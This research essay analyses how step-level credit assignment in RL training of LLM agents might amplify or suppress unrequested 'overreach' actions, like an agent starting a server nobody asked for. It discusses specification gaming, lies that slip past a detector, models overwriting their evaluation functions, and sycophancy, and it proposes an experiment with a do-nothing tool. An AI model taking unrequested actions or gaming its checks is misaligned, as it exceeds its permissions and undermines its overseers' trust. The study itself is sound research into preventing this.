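If useless actions spread because training gives every step of a successful attempt equal credit, then giving each step its own credit should stop them. In 2026, researchers proposed many ways to do this. They aimed to raise success rates, and their results provide little evidence about overreach. But the formulas show how each method would treat a stray server.

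Most of the tests use two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent types commands to do household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that fits a description and buys it.

### Judging steps in hindsight

Tan and colleagues call their method HCAPO. It turns their hindsight ratio, $\rho$, into credit. The ratio is above 1 if, given the successful result, an action looks more probable than the average step in the same attempt. Leaving out a discount for early steps, the advantage of step $t$ in attempt $i$ is

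$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \omega\,\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The first part is ordinary GRPO. In the hindsight part, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\rho r$ over the group, and $\omega$ sets how much hindsight counts. If the hindsight part is negative in a successful attempt, the algorithm replaces it with zero.

A step in a successful attempt therefore never gets less credit than under GRPO. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, a stray server in a successful attempt still gets at least +1.73. It usually gets more, because failures count as zero and pull $\mu$ down to about 0.25. Even a server with half the typical score ($\rho = 0.5$) is then above the average. Typical steps get a larger bonus, however, so the average push on this server is downward. Other inert actions can be pushed upward.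 If the model associates an unrequested summary file with finished work, the file will score well in hindsight, and HCAPO will strengthen the habit of writing one even if it contributes nothing. The average push on an inert action is zero under GRPO, but under HCAPO it depends on how strongly the model associates the action with success.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% in ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop. WebShop attempts also shortened from 7.8 steps to about 5.8. Tan and colleagues report that redundant actions became rarer, but they define these as actions with a low hindsight score. Training rewards high hindsight scores, so the number of these actions could fall even if the scores had nothing to do with usefulness. The shorter attempts are better evidence of less waste, although a short attempt can still contain an action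 nobody requested.

A later method, *RELACE* (2026), scores the same action with and without knowledge of the outcome, in both failures and successes. It therefore avoids comparing a server with unrelated steps. But if the final output lists the running server, the method can still produce the spurious contributions that Meulemans and colleagues described.

### Comparing what happened next

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes two kinds of credit. The trajectory-level part, $A^E$, compares whole attempts, as GRPO does. The step-level part, $A^S$, finds steps in different attempts where the agent saw the same thing, and compares the rewards that followed. The mixture is

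$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

where $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was, compared with the average for that attempt. A typical step gets 75% of its credit from the step-level comparison, and a step twice as surprising gets all of it.

Starting a server is rare, so its credit would probably come mostly from the step-level comparison. That comparison removes the effect of luck before step 17 but not after it. Suppose all eight attempts reach the same screen at step 17 and two later pass. If one of those two starts a server there, the step-level comparison also gives the server +1.73, apart from any discount. If no other attempt reaches that screen, the algorithm falls back on a comparison across the whole task. This would happen often in coding, where attempts soon contain different text.

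GACA reached 96.9% success in ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with a published 72.8% for GRPO. The study's own version with only trajectory-level credit reached 85.9%, so much of that gap comes from other differences in training. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt cut success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get finer credit. But the main result for each model size comes from a single training run, which can't show whether useless habits vary from run to run.

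### Penalising repeated failures

The method in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* uses the environment's replies. A reply such as "Nothing happens" gives a step a score of −1, a reply such as "You pick up ..." gives +1, and other replies give 0. A second score looks at the last few steps. It is −1 if every reply was negative, a smaller penalty if none was positive, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the two scores, each with its own coefficient, to get $C_t$, and multiplies the step's return by

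$$w_t = \text{clip}(1 + \lambda C_t,\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max})$$

This discourages an agent from trying the same locked door ten times, but it can also encourage useless actions. With a single pass-or-fail reward, failed attempts have a return of zero, so the weight matters only in successful ones. Suppose half of all attempts pass whether or not the agent picks up an irrelevant object. If picking it up has a weight of 1.4 and leaving it has a weight of 1, the average return is 0.7 with the object and 0.5 without it, so training will strengthen the useless action. A cloud service that confirms each new server could have the same effect. Contrary to the hitchhiking argument, the steady growth here comes from finer credit, not trajectory-level credit.

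With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate in ALFWorld rose from 92.0% with the underlying method to 95.3%. The true gain may be smaller, since the GACA study gives 94.9% for a newer version of the underlying method. Using only one of the two scores gave 91.0% or 91.4%, slightly worse than using neither. The average weight rose to between 1.4 and 1.5 during training. The paper takes this as a sign of more effective actions, but an agent that had learned to take any action the game confirms would produce the same curve.

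### Longer attempts and missing measurements

Zhang reports that researchers have tested current credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than many software tasks take. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat longer attempts, using research questions that took its trained agents about 38 turns on average. The agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns that mattered. Turns cited only in successful attempts get extra credit, and turns cited only in failed attempts can get an extra penalty. Uncited turns keep the credit of the whole attempt, so a stray server that no summary mentions is treated the same as under GRPO.

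Accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 27.7% under GRPO to 40.6%. Without the extra penalty, accuracy fell to 26.5%, and the agent searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think the bonus for cited turns encouraged this behavior. An unbalanced bonus can therefore itself cause unneeded actions.

None of these four studies measured overreach, and none can show whether ordinary GRPO makes useless actions more common. *ProAS* (2026) comes closer. It reports that "unreasonable" actions made up 41.6% of successful GRPO attempts in ALFWorld and 39.6% in WebShop, and concludes that uniform credit reinforces them. But those shares mean little without the figures for all attempts, and the same study found that actions that did not advance the task were heavily concentrated in failed attempts.

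### What exact credit would change

Suppose a developer could measure every action's true advantage. If nothing the agent could do at step 17 affected its chance of success, every choice there would get zero credit. Starting a server would then not become more common at that step just because the attempts that included it happened to succeed more often in one batch. This would remove the drift that comes from crediting the action itself, but it would not remove an existing habit, because zero credit is not a penalty. An agent that already started a useless server in 10% of attempts would keep starting one, however much the server cost the company.

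Exact credit would still strengthen useful overreach, with less noise than trajectory-level credit. In the two-plan example, it would still favour the thorough plan, and the stray servers would still come with that plan. Spillover through shared parameters would also remain.

Real methods can only approximate exact credit. One option is to restore the state before and after each step and run the task to the end eight times from each state. For an inert action, this cuts the variance of the credit to a quarter of what a single outcome gives. For a 40-step attempt, it takes about as much computing as 160 more attempts. Zhang notes that no study has settled whether that computing would be better used for more attempts with cruder credit.

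Corrections that work in only one direction carry another risk. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that the text of tool calls can receive negative credit overall. Its remedy raises a negative total to zero but leaves a positive total unchanged. In the earlier example of two attempts with a useless server, the batch totals were +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5, with an average of zero. If the server were the only tool, replacing −0.5 with zero would raise the average to +0.28. Unlucky batches would no longer offset lucky ones, so drift would become steady growth. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) warns that credit for repairs can similarly reward an agent for making mistakes and then fixing them. An agent could likewise earn credit for shutting down a server it should never have started.

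### Changing the reward or the prompt

Penalizing each unrequested action gives useless overreach a disadvantage it otherwise lacks. A penalty of 0.05 per server would be as easy to learn from as the wasted step in the earlier 10-step task, while a penalty of 0.01 would take about 25 times as many attempts to learn from.

GRPO can greatly magnify a small penalty. If all eight attempts in a group pass and one is penalized for a server, that attempt's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Even a tiny penalty can therefore remove useless servers on tasks the agent always solves, but it can do as much harm if it falls on the wrong action.

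A penalty on every step or message is easier to apply but less precise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each question an agent asks before making a clinical decision, and warns that the agent may commit to a decision after one question. A coding agent penalized for each message also has a reason to start a server without asking.

A penalty for departing from the starting model works differently. For a single decision, the policy that best balances reward against a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

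$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If every choice is equally good, the best policy is the starting one, so the penalty counteracts drift but also preserves any bad habit the model began with. A useful overreach can still grow. If starting a server raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, a 2% habit grows to 5% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 75% with $\beta = 0.02$.

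This penalty also measures changes in probability rather than consequences. Raising the probability of starting a server from 2% to 10% incurs the same penalty as doing so for a harmless synonym. The essay *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* similarly argues that developers want to limit changes in outcomes, and that making drastic actions less likely doesn't eliminate them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue on theoretical grounds that such a penalty may not reliably control an advanced agent when the starting model is a text predictor. They consider today's systems too weak to show exactly this failure.

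Graders that judge how an agent did a task can penalise both useful and useless overreach if authorisation is one of their criteria, but often it isn't. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each step on whether it reveals relevant information, completes something the task requires, or is invalid. A valid command that starts an unneeded server would get no penalty under these criteria. Adding a criterion for authorisation would be especially valuable in groups where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because the outcome reward provides no training signal there. Early in *TRCA*'s training, 85.6% of groups contained no successful attempt.

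The penalty must also outweigh the benefit. If a server raises the success rate from 25% to 40% and the grader detects half of such servers, the penalty has to exceed 0.30. On a task that is impossible within the rules, overreach could raise the success rate by much more. If the grader is unreliable, the agent may also learn which overreach goes undetected.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) keeps a flawed reward and changes the prompt instead. The method collects a model's answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains the model as if it had given those answers to a more permissive prompt. In the server example, a developer could collect attempts under an instruction to create nothing the user hasn't requested, then train as if the prompt had allowed extra resources. If the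 strict instruction cut server starts from 2% to 0.5%, imitating the successful attempts would teach the model the lower rate even if servers made no difference to success. Recontextualization could therefore weaken a useless habit that exact credit would leave unchanged.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini learned from whichever of 50 answers scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as a keyword count. Ordinary training increased gaming, while recontextualization reduced it below its starting level. A general instruction to overfit the measure worked better than one that named the specific trick, so developers may not need to foresee every kind of overreach.

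Another experiment trained a Llama model with a reward that favoured lies a detector had missed. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization scored higher than both ordinary training and a stronger departure penalty on a reward that gave lies no credit. When the detector caught 95%, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%, so the technique is evidently unnecessary with a good grader. A 2026 version of the paper adds experiments in which recontextualization prevented models from overwriting their evaluation functions and from becoming sycophantic.

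Azarbal and colleagues also found that the method sometimes made models slightly worse at following instructions. This is a drawback when the method is used to reduce overreach, because overreach often means ignoring an instruction. They have not established whether the method keeps working over long training runs.

### A tool that does nothing

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give a coding agent one tool that appears to reserve an extra machine but does nothing, and another that reserves one and raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The tools would have similar names and replies, and researchers would swap the names between runs so that the model's existing associations favoured neither tool. The prompt would tell the agent not to reserve machines without asking, so using either one without asking would be overreach.

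Calling the do-nothing tool must not affect whether the agent passes the task. An agent that believes it has a second machine might waste time trying to use it. Researchers could test for such effects by restoring saved states and rerunning the task with and without the call. If half of all attempts pass, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 9,800 reruns with the call and 9,800 without it. Calls to the tools should also not count towards the step limit, because otherwise calling the do-nothing tool would slightly lower the agent's chance of passing.

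Before reinforcement learning, researchers would insert calls to both tools into transcripts at known rates, such as 2% or 10% of opportunities, and train the model to imitate them. In one version, they would insert the do-nothing calls at random to test whether success strengthens whatever actions happen to be present. In another, they would insert them in 30% of attempts that follow a thorough plan and 5% of those that follow a minimal plan, which succeeds less often, to test whether a useless action spreads with a better plan.

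*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers a guide to the starting rate of the useful tool. In a puzzle world, small models learned a rare but correct action either everywhere or not at all. The two outcomes were equally likely when the action was expected to succeed in about 35 groups. If that figure held here, and 60% of attempts with the useful tool passed, a tool present in 2% of attempts would need about 380 groups of eight for even odds of being learned. At 0.1% it would need about 7,300, and many shorter runs would miss it by chance. The threshold varied with learning rate and model size, so these numbers are only a starting point.

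The main experiment would vary three things:

- task length, at 10, 40 and 160 steps, with difficulty adjusted so that half of all attempts pass at first;
- credit, either for the whole trajectory or for each step, estimated by rerunning from saved states;
- a cost of either 0 or 0.05 for each call to either tool.

With the penalty, the useful tool would still be worth using, but the do-nothing tool would be at a clear disadvantage. Researchers should use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that the penalty keeps its intended size. They should not divide by attempt length either, because the noise would then change with the horizon.

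Training each of the 12 combinations of these settings with 20 random seeds would take 240 runs. In Zhang's audit, only 9 of 27 studies of agents or multi-agent systems reported repeating training at all. One control would make the same attempts without learning. Another would use coin-flip rewards to show what the algorithm does when no plan is better than another.

The main measurement is the change in each tool's log-odds per opportunity. The average probability would be misleading, because chance alone slightly raises the average probability of a rare action. If drift typically moves the logit by 0.44, as in the earlier example, 20 runs could usually detect an average rise from 2% to 2.6%. The explanations predict the following results when there is no cost:

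| Explanation | Do-nothing tool, inserted at random | Do-nothing tool, inserted mainly with the better plan | Useful tool | Effect of accurate step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | Same rate per opportunity | Same rate per opportunity | Same rate per opportunity | None |
| Success strengthens everything present | Rises in most runs | Rises in most runs | Rises | Stops the rise of the do-nothing tool |
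| Drift | Rises in some runs, falls in others | Rises in some runs, falls in others | Varies between runs | Reduces the variation |
| Shared plan | No consistent change | Rises towards 30% | Rises if the better plan includes it | Rise continues |
| Shared parameters | Can change consistently | Can change within each plan | Can change beyond what its usefulness explains | Change continues |
| Instrumental value | No consistent change | No consistent change | Rises | Makes the rise more reliable |
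| Forgetting the instruction | More common late in long attempts, even without learning | Same | Same | None |

Several of these could be true at once. If the randomly inserted do-nothing tool spread consistently, the agent might be confusing it with the useful tool. Runs without the useful tool would test this. If the do-nothing tool became rarer everywhere, researchers should check whether the agent was using all its tools less, as the finding about negative credit for tool calls suggests it might.

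Runs that insert the do-nothing tool at random and leave out the useful tool would be the decisive test of the hitchhiking argument. If the do-nothing tool's log-odds rose on average under trajectory-level credit, rose more on longer tasks, and stopped rising under step-level credit, the argument would be right in its original form, and the zero result would be missing something important about real training. If the tool spread only when it came with the better plan, finer credit would be the wrong remedy, and a penalty or a grader would be more promising.

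Geodesic's toy model already implements parts of this design in simulation by varying starting rates and repeating training from the same starting point. The do-nothing tool would test the same ideas in a language model whose strategies share parameters.

A smaller study could begin with existing ALFWorld agents. Researchers could count how often an agent moves an object unrelated to its chore, before and after training, under GRPO and under a step-level method. Household chores are too short to settle the question of length, but the comparison would measure unrequested actions, which the studies of step-level credit did not do.
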